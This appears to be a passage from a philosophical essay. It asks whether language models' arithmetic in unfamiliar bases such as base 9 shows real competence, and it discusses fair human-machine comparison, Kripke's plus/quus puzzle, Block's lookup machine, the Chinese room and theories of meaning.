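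They also concede in a footnote that it is arguable whether their test gave the models enough opportunity to work out the answers. They suggest that solved examples may count as extra opportunity, and note that a sizeable gap remained even with 16 of them. But solved examples differ from extra time for a person, because they supply new information, such as what 5 + 8 is in base 9, while time lets someone use the information they already have. Longer written reasoning is more like extra time, and it did help small reasoning models in base 7.

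What counts as ideal conditions is also open to dispute. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Pencil and paper are surely appropriate for a person adding in base 9, and written steps seem to be the equivalent for a model. But someone who gets the right answer from a calculator hasn't shown that they can add, and neither has a model that leaves the addition to a Python program.

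### What could get in a model's way?

We usually explain people's slips by their limited memory and attention. According to *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), models' systematic errors in language have no equally straightforward explanation. If the same were true of their errors in arithmetic, we would have little reason to treat those errors as failures of performance.

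Millière and Rathkopf identify several things that can make a competent model fail, including irrelevant demands in the question. Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question required the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a different skill from being sensitive to grammar.

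A model may also have too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses before it writes anything. One test sentence was about putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps, then having to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The same model filled the blank with "jars" after few repetitions but preferred "glow sticks" after more.

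The third possibility, interference, is the closest to what happens to people in base 9. A network may have one mechanism that would give the right answer and another that overrides it. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add with remainders developed a general method while its memorised answers still dominated its output. The small reasoning model may be another case, because it worked out the right base-7 digits for 66 + 50 and then wrote the decimal sum.

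Interference explains a failure only if the model has a mechanism for getting the right answer, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out. When Llama made mistakes with months, the right sum was often still present inside the model, so it is plausible that those errors have the same cause as people's. That explanation is unsupported for Gemma's errors in base 8, because nobody has found a correct base-8 sum inside the model when it writes the decimal one.

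### Making the comparison fair

Psychologists who compare infants or animals with adults have long faced this problem. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

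Firestone recommends similar care with machines and describes three ways to make a comparison "species-fair". All his examples come from image recognition, but each has a counterpart in arithmetic.

| Way to make the test fairer | What researchers did with images | What it could mean in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine a human limitation | Made networks view pictures through a model of the retina. The changes needed to fool the networks then fooled people as well | Use invented digits, so that a model can't recall sums it has read |
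| Give people a machine's limitation | Made people label patterns of noise using only the labels available to a network. They agreed with the network more often than chance | Make people say the answer at once, starting with the leftmost digit |
| Adapt the task to each | Tested networks on fragments of pictures chosen for networks, not for people. An apparent difference in how they recognise objects disappeared | Put spaces between digits, so that a model doesn't receive 27 as one token |

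A fair comparison also gives people and models similar instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest of these better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

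The same imbalance affects any comparison between Krajcsi and Szabó's students and GPT-4. The students first had practice and feedback, and the results exclude those who still got more than 20% wrong. The same cutoff would have excluded GPT-4 from the base-9 test of two-digit sums when it was given no solved examples (61% wrong) and, narrowly, when it was given four (20.3% wrong), but not when it was given 16 (11.6% wrong). The students had the easier task of judging answers, but the example shows how much preparation can affect who seems competent.

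A fair test would give people and models the same sums in bases 8, 9 and 10, with the same explanation and practice problems. Both groups would answer some sums immediately and others with unlimited written work. If written work closed the accuracy gap between bases for people but not for models, that would support Wu and colleagues' hypothesis.

A machine can still do much worse than people when the test is fair. Firestone describes work by Kim and colleagues on image-recognition networks, which could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another but not whether two shapes were the same. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, though he allows that another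 test might still reveal the ability. Likewise, a failure in base 9 would be strong evidence against a model if it persisted after experimenters had dealt with the likely obstacles.

### Reading, explaining and checking

Lack of practice explains a model's failure less well than a person's. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that models learn from so much of the internet that they have memorised a far wider range of material than an average person. GPT-4 was probably trained on many more explanations of number bases, and more worked sums in them, than the trainee teachers saw when they learned to reason in base 8 in under 20 hours of classes. If a person had read that much about base 9 and still got most two-digit sums wrong, we would suspect that lack of practice was not the only cause. But GPT-4 was also trained on vastly more decimal sums than any person has seen, so its decimal habits may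 be harder to override.

Models can also fail to follow a rule they can explain. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and another model explained perfectly how to compare decimals such as 9.90 and 9.11, but didn't compare them reliably. The paper presents this as evidence that language models have separate, uncoordinated abilities for explaining a procedure and carrying it out.

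People also struggle with arithmetic in unfamiliar bases, but perhaps not in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. An exam works because nobody with one of the usual human misunderstandings can pass it. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the exam without understanding the subject.

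Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40% when asked to edit one. They also got about 27% wrong when judging examples, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

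This argument is a good reason not to assume that a model's errors have human causes, but it is less persuasive for arithmetic than for poetry. It depends on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is fair for haiku, but a person can correctly state the rule for carrying in base 9 and still get the next sum wrong.

People can usually find such a mistake if they go over their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was poor at this. The model had to choose the better of two worked solutions to a base-9 sum, one correct and the other correct only in base 10. The wrong solution contained steps such as 5 + 8 = 13, which should be 14 in base 9. With simple instructions, GPT-4 chose correctly only 20% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so it seems to have preferred the decimal solution. With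 a fuller prompt that included criteria and a reference answer, it was right over 90% of the time.

Checking helps only as much as the check is accurate. Liu and colleagues analyse a calculation with N steps in which the solver repeats each step until a result passes a check. If a fraction α of the results that pass are still wrong, the chance of getting every step right can be as low as

(1 − α)ᴺ,

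even with unlimited retries. For a ten-column sum to come out right 95% of the time, the check could let through a wrong column only about once in 200. A solver who sometimes forgets a carry can meet that standard by looking again. One who believes that 5 + 8 is 13 in base 9 will approve the same wrong column every time, whether the solver is a person or a model.

### Is the gap trivial?

Another objection to the base-9 test is that its result was obvious, because most written sums are decimal and a model trained on text will therefore do better in base 10. Wu and colleagues accept that their results parallel the well-known gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. But they argue that an ideal learner would form a general idea of addition and apply it under new conditions, much as physicists use mathematics to make predictions about universes very different from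 ours.

I think their answer succeeds against the objection but doesn't help much with the comparison to people.

If we explain the gap between decimal and other bases by saying that decimal text is more common, we assume that the model's skill depends on having seen similar sums, which is what the test was meant to find out. A predictable result can still be evidence against the claim that a model has a fully general procedure for addition.

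People aren't ideal learners either. Wu and colleagues also asked models for the notes of well-known tunes in unusual keys. A musician may recall the notes in the usual key and then transpose them, an extra step that leaves more room for error. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on this method may itself be a sign that it is too closely fitted to the usual key. By the same reasoning, a person who adds in base 8 by converting to decimal may well be too closely fitted to base 10, but this doesn't show that the person fails to understand numbers.

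Wu and colleagues say that human behaviour is largely irrelevant, since a language model needn't copy human intelligence. Their main claim is that the models' skills are less general than high scores on familiar tasks suggest. The analogy with people doesn't weaken that claim, which is about how widely a skill applies, not whether a person or model with that skill understands numbers.

### Telling slips from missing understanding

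A wrong answer in base 9 can come from a slip, from not knowing an addition fact, or from misunderstanding the base. Only the last would show that the solver doesn't grasp how the numerals work. The table shows what we would expect in each case when a solver adds 5 and 8 in base 9, where the answer is 14.

| | Slip | Unknown fact | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Usually 14 | Varying answers | 13 nearly every time |
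| More time | Finds the mistake | Works out 14 by counting or converting | Still 13 |
| A few solved examples | Little to gain | Learns the facts shown, and uses them in new sums | May correct the idea, or only copy the examples |

GPT-4 made too many errors in base 9 for them to be ordinary slips. With written steps, it got 38.6% of two-digit sums right. If the two columns were equally difficult and their errors were independent, it got each column wrong about 38% of the time, compared with about 1% in base 10. Missing or unreliable addition facts are a more likely explanation, and wrong facts accounted for most of the base-16 mistakes that Zhu and colleagues examined. Gemma's tendency to end base-8 answers in 8 or 9 looks more like a misunderstanding, since those digits don't exist in base 8.

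Repeated attempts help identify slips, because a slip shouldn't happen every time. Liu and colleagues tested 320 combinations of model, base, operation and length, and in 235 of them the model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts. Total failure is harder to interpret. In 1,600 attempts at 50 problems, the smallest model never solved a seven-digit multiplication in base 7. But multiplying two seven-digit numbers by the school method takes 49 single-digit products. If each had a 12% chance of going wrong, only about 0.2% of attempts would succeed, even if the model did everything else perfectly. Liu and colleagues warn that a failure within 32 attempts doesn't establish a permanent limit. Repeated attempts are more informative on short sums, because slips have fewer chances to accumulate.

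Extra time helps only if the solver can use it. If a model does no better with written steps, it may lack the necessary facts, or it may have settled on the decimal answer before it started writing. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by supplying the base-9 addition table. A solver who understands place value should then improve a great deal, as GPT-4 did when Zhu and colleagues gave it a library of rules. The base-9 library that GPT-4 produced from its own work contained 124 rules, all but one correct, and covered 85.5% of the rules it needed.

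Transfer is the most demanding of these tests, because the experimenter can choose examples that leave out what the solver will need. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on sums of numbers below 100 written in base 9. When they tested it on new sums selected at random, it was 100% accurate. They then trained it again without a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were within ten of 50. The model still had over 95% of all the sums to learn from, but it was much less accurate in the middle of the missing block.

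A person who could add everything around that block would be unlikely to fail inside it, so this failure doesn't resemble a human one. The base didn't cause it, because GPT-2 failed in the same way when Hu and colleagues ran the experiment in base 10. In both bases, it had learned to rely on neighbouring sums. Models did much better when Hu and colleagues trained them to recite the rules of addition and follow them step by step. After training on numbers of up to five digits, they were over 95% accurate on numbers of up to 12.

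## If a model succeeds, what follows?

Suppose a model gets every sum right on a long base-9 test. It can't have ignored the instruction about the base, but any finite list of correct answers fits many different rules, so the model may be following one that departs from base 9 on some sum the test left out. And even a system that adds perfectly in every base may have no model of the things people count.

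### Many rules fit the same answers

In base 9, 12 + 23 is 35 (eleven plus twenty-one is thirty-two). The answer is also written 35 in base 10 and every other base from 6 up, because no column adds up to more than five. A model that answers 35 could be using any of those bases. Of the 5,184 sums of two two-digit numerals in base 9, 1,260, or about 24%, have an answer with the same digits in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore kept such sums out of their test.

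Sums with a carry are more informative, but they still don't show exactly how the model got its answer. For example, a model that answers 100 to 27 + 62 in base 9 isn't simply adding in base 10, but it could be using a crude rule that adds 11 to the decimal sum whenever a column reaches nine.

| Rule | 12 + 23 | 27 + 62 | 25 + 16 | 127 + 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 35 | 89 | 41 | 389 |
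| Decimal sum, plus 11 if any column reaches nine | 35 | 100 | 52 | 400 |
| Base 9 | 35 | 100 | 42 | 400 |
| Base 9, but always 5 for numerals of three or more digits | 35 | 100 | 42 | 5 |

The crude rule gives the wrong answer on the third sum. It is less far-fetched than it looks, since some models seem to have treated base-8 addition as adding 22 to the decimal sum. The rule in the last row fails only on longer numerals. A longer test rules out more rules, but there will always be others that agree with base 9 on every sum tested and differ on the next one.

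### Plus and quus

The rule in the last row resembles one that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

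All your earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic says that if you want to go on using the word as you always have, you should answer 5. The number 57 is arbitrary, because everyone has a largest number they have ever added.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but the puzzle is to say which fact about you makes it false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic allows you perfect knowledge of your past behaviour and your own mind, so the difficulty isn't poor memory. Saying that you learned a general rule doesn't help either, because the sceptic can interpret the words of that rule just as oddly.

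One reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125, even before anyone asked. But your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, so a person might have dispositions about sums they will never attempt. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without first being altered, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to add such numbers.

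Mistakes are another problem for this reply. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she has correctly computed some other function, yet we want to say that she added wrongly. Similarly, if a model always gives 80 for 27 + 62 in base 9, we can't tell from its outputs alone whether it is making a mistake in base-9 addition or correctly computing another function.

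Kripke's answer, developed on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to a community. We say that people mean addition by "plus" when their answers agree with ours often enough, and when their wrong answers look like slips in a procedure we recognise. Answering 28 for 19 + 19 meets that standard because it looks like a forgotten carry, but answering 5 for 68 + 57 doesn't look like any such slip. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes a related view of language, in which rules are models of the consistencies in people's behaviour and don't produce that behaviour.

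By this standard, errors matter as much as correct answers. A model that sometimes answers 90 instead of 100 for 27 + 62 in base 9 has missed one of two carries, so it appears to be adding. There would be less reason to think so if its wrong answers were unrelated to the sum, even if its overall score were the same.

### Language models and longer sums

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. They compare a model's training data to a person's past sums, and argue that a good score, even on unfamiliar questions, doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule. They therefore tested how models perform when the rule stays the same but the problems get larger.

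In one experiment, researchers trained models on decimal sums up to a certain length and tested them on slightly longer ones. Some models had "number features", meaning that the researchers added a code for each number's value to the input and trained the model to keep track of things such as carries. Some had "column labels", which marked the column each digit belonged to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

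| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, with number features | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with number features | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| The same, with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
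| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Random slips can't explain such a sudden drop. If Llama had only made an occasional mistake in each column, its accuracy should have stayed at around 90% on sums one or two digits longer. People who can add 15-digit numbers on paper can also add 16-digit numbers.

Lining up the digits was probably part of the difficulty. Column labels contain no information about carrying, but they raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully separate the ability to represent long numerals from the ability to add them.

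They also used probes to look for the last digit of each number and of the sum in Llama's internal activity, just before it began its answer. In the model without number features, the probes recovered the last digits of the two numbers 87% and 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time (guessing would give 10%). With number features, they recovered the sum's last digit 84.8% of the time. This model still failed on almost all sums three or four digits longer than those it had trained on, so having the right information about short sums wasn't enough to add long ones.

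Despite the low figure of 12.7%, the model must have worked out the last digits of most sums of familiar lengths at some point, because it got 94% of those sums entirely right. It may have done so later, while writing the answer, or in a form that the probe couldn't read.

In another experiment, the researchers gave models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. At five digits, Qwen got 90 of 100 sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a zero for every column, which would give 100,000, but then gave the right answer, 96,460. It evidently found the answer some other way. So even when a model writes out its working, a correct answer doesn't show that it used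 the procedure written there.

Barman and colleagues also tested how well models apply a rule they have stated correctly. They asked Qwen3-32B to turn word problems into formulas, such as (a − b − c) × d for the income from eggs left over after breakfast and baking. It found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. When it applied each of those 191 formulas to a similar problem with new numbers, it got 181 right, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits.

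None of the ten models in these prompting experiments had more than 70 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' longer reasoning. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

### Does this count against people as well?

Kripke's argument was originally about people. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so if past use can't determine which rule a model follows, it can't determine which rule a person follows either. Even if a model added thousand-digit numbers perfectly, a sceptic could still say it was computing a version of quus that differs from plus only on longer numbers. The argument therefore can't be used to show that people have something models lack.

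The sudden failure on longer sums is evidence against the claim that those models had learned a general procedure for addition, and this evidence doesn't depend on Kripke's argument. Barman and colleagues expect a system that follows a rule to get worse gradually, as memory and other resources run out. That seems true of people adding on paper, although the study didn't test people.

Barman and colleagues argue that the appeal to a community applies differently to people and models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of answers. But a student sitting an exam also faces a fixed list. It is fairer to compare how people and models learned to give their answers, and developers do train chatbots on people's judgments of their output. Barman and colleagues make a stronger point about communities when they argue that agreement on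 the correct answer doesn't show what ability produced it.

Kripke's puzzle is about what makes it true that someone is adding, which is a separate question from how other people can tell. He rejects the reply that you meant plus rather than quus because plus is simpler. But simplicity is still a good reason for an experimenter to ignore quus when choosing between explanations of a test result. The rules worth worrying about are those that a model could plausibly have learned, such as adding in decimal and then correcting.

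### Looking up every answer

A system might also look up each answer instead of following a rule of addition. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that does this for conversation. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team of programmers could in principle record all the sensible ones. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It could hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says.

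Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence of his own ability. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees about the conversation machine, arguing that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

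Nobody could build Block's machine. By his rough estimate, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a similar machine for two-digit sums would be easy to build. A table for base 9 needs only 5,184 entries, and one covering every base from 2 to 36 needs about 12 million, which would fit on a phone. Perfect scores on two-digit sums, in however many bases, therefore can't rule out that a model is using such a table.

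Longer sums can rule out a memorised list of answers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagines a person who can't add, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and get back the totals. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a thin pamphlet would be enough if it had a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns. Levesque argues that someone who memorised the pamphlet would really have learned to add.

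The procedure counts as addition because it breaks numbers into parts and extends easily to longer numbers, whatever the size of its table. Levesque points out that the same approach works in binary with a two-by-two table, or in base 100 with a much larger one. Someone who knew the pamphlet could add in base 9 with little more than a new nine-by-nine table.

No matter how long the sums are, correct answers can't distinguish between procedures that always give the same result, such as adding column by column in base 9 and adding in decimal with a perfect correction. Looking inside the model can distinguish between them, as it did when researchers found that Llama works out the month six months after August by first adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A lookup table would go straight to February without the intermediate 14.

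Internal evidence helps with the practical question, but it doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic. A mechanism inside a network is finite and sometimes goes wrong, and we can call an output a malfunction only if we have already decided what the mechanism was supposed to compute. Internal evidence is also hard to do without, as Block shows in answering an objection about competence. If we say that people could talk sensibly for ever with unlimited memory, we have to distinguish their memory from the mechanisms that use it. Likewise, to say that a model could add numbers of any length if it had more room to write, we need some idea of the mechanism that would use the room.

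### An octopus that can add

Knowing that a model used a general procedure for addition would not show that it understood what numbers are for. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate Bender's argument about form and meaning with a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus.

Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the speakers. It gets through small talk without trouble. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise, since it has never come across a coconut or a rope. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her.

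Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only to predict strings of text would be unable to do simple sums. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", their term for such a system.

They were wrong about this. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B were trained only to predict text, and both got over three-quarters of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right. Current chatbots aren't a fair test, because their training goes beyond predicting text.

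Bender and Koller could reply that addition turns out not to require meaning. They say something similar about translation, accepting that if a system trained only on text learned to translate accurately, then accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply is consistent, but if GPT-2's failure at sums was a sign that it lacked meaning, a later model's success should count at least a little as evidence that it has meaning.

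Another concession in their paper suggests why they were wrong. They argue that a model trained on Java programs couldn't learn to run them, because a program's text doesn't include what the program does. But they accept that some Java files contain tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests could learn something about meaning. Written sums are much like these tests, since they pair an input such as 3 + 5 with its output, 8.

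The octopus also has access to examples of numbers, but not of coconuts. If the islanders did their accounts in base 9, it could learn to answer 27 + 62 with 100, but it still couldn't pick out eighty-one coconuts, because it doesn't know which things are coconuts. It can, however, count clicks on the cable, and three clicks are as good an example of three as three coconuts are. A system that receives only text is therefore less cut off from numbers than from ropes and bears. Good scores in base 9 would be evidence that it had learned about numbers, but not that it had learned about ropes or bears.

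### The Chinese room

Bender and Koller expect that a system that doesn't understand meaning will eventually respond in a way that reveals this. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that it might never do so. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a book of rules for responding to Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the language. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position because it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

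According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle relies on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules about the form of symbols) isn't enough for semantics (meaning). If he is right, a perfect score in every base would not be evidence of understanding. Finding the column procedure inside the network wouldn't be either, because that procedure is a rule about the form of symbols.

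A common reply is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of Searle and book does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, which would put the whole system inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Levesque designed the adding room to challenge this answer. Whether you learn anything by memorising a book depends on the book, and someone who memorises the pamphlet does learn to add. He argues that if a book of answers is impossible even for adding twenty numbers, we shouldn't assume that anyone could fake Chinese without knowing it.

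This reply works better for the ability to add than for understanding. Levesque admits that the person in the room may never realise that the symbols stand for numbers, particularly if the pamphlet uses unfamiliar signs for the digits. Such a person could add without mistakes but wouldn't think to use the procedure to work out how many eggs two boxes hold. A model with a general procedure for column addition could be in the same position. Success in base 9 would then show that it can add, and we would need other tests, such as word problems and counting, to tell whether it connects adding with quantities.

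### Can numerals get their meaning from one another?

Searle assumes that relations between symbols can't amount to meaning. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill disagreed in a 2022 paper, *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*. They argued that much of a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. People understand many words, such as "justice", that don't pick out any object. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't tell from a model's training data or design whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states are related.

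Numbers suit this view especially well. Nine is hard to define except by its relations to other numbers, such as coming after eight and being three times three. If a model treated 81 in base 10 and 100 in base 9 as the same number, and used that equivalence in sums and comparisons, it would capture much of what there is to know about that number. On this view, a base test, together with internal evidence, could support the claim that a model understands number words.

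Correct addition alone doesn't show that a model's numerals have their usual meanings, though. Suppose that every numeral stood for twice the usual number, so that 3 meant six and 5 meant ten. The sum 3 + 5 = 8 would still be true, because six plus ten is sixteen, and so would every other correct sum in any base. Multiplication would distinguish the two meanings, because 3 × 5 = 15 would now mean that six times ten is thirty, which is false. Asking how many letters there are in "egg" would also distinguish them. A defender of conceptual role can accept this and conclude that we should test more of the relations between numbers.

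A different reply to Searle, defended by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), is that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world. They draw on theories in which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. They argue that training can provide such a function, especially when people's feedback rewards a model for being right about the world as well as for producing likely text. In their view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things, and adding one wouldn't guarantee that it does.

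On this account, the best result from a base test would be an internal state that stands for twenty-five when the model reads 27 in base 9, a state that training has strengthened because it led to correct answers. Numbers are an awkward case because they don't cause anything, so they can't leave traces in training data as coconuts do. But the same puzzle arises for how people refer to numbers.

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* sets a stricter standard. It proposes that symbols get their meaning from a system's ability to pick out the objects they refer to, so a fair test has to cover everything a person can do in the world, not only conversation. For example, a robot might be asked to fetch 12 eggs, with the number written in base 9, and have to bring back eleven. Correct answers to written sums in base 9 could be evidence for only one part of that ability, working out how many eggs to bring.

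None of these views makes a base test informative about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle argues that a program alone isn't sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality (the property of being about something). An internal model of numbers bears on intentionality at most. Nobody supposes that pocket calculators feel anything when they add, and babies presumably have experiences long before they can add. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* argues that even a robot that passed the full test might have no mind, because we could explain everything it did without assuming it had one.
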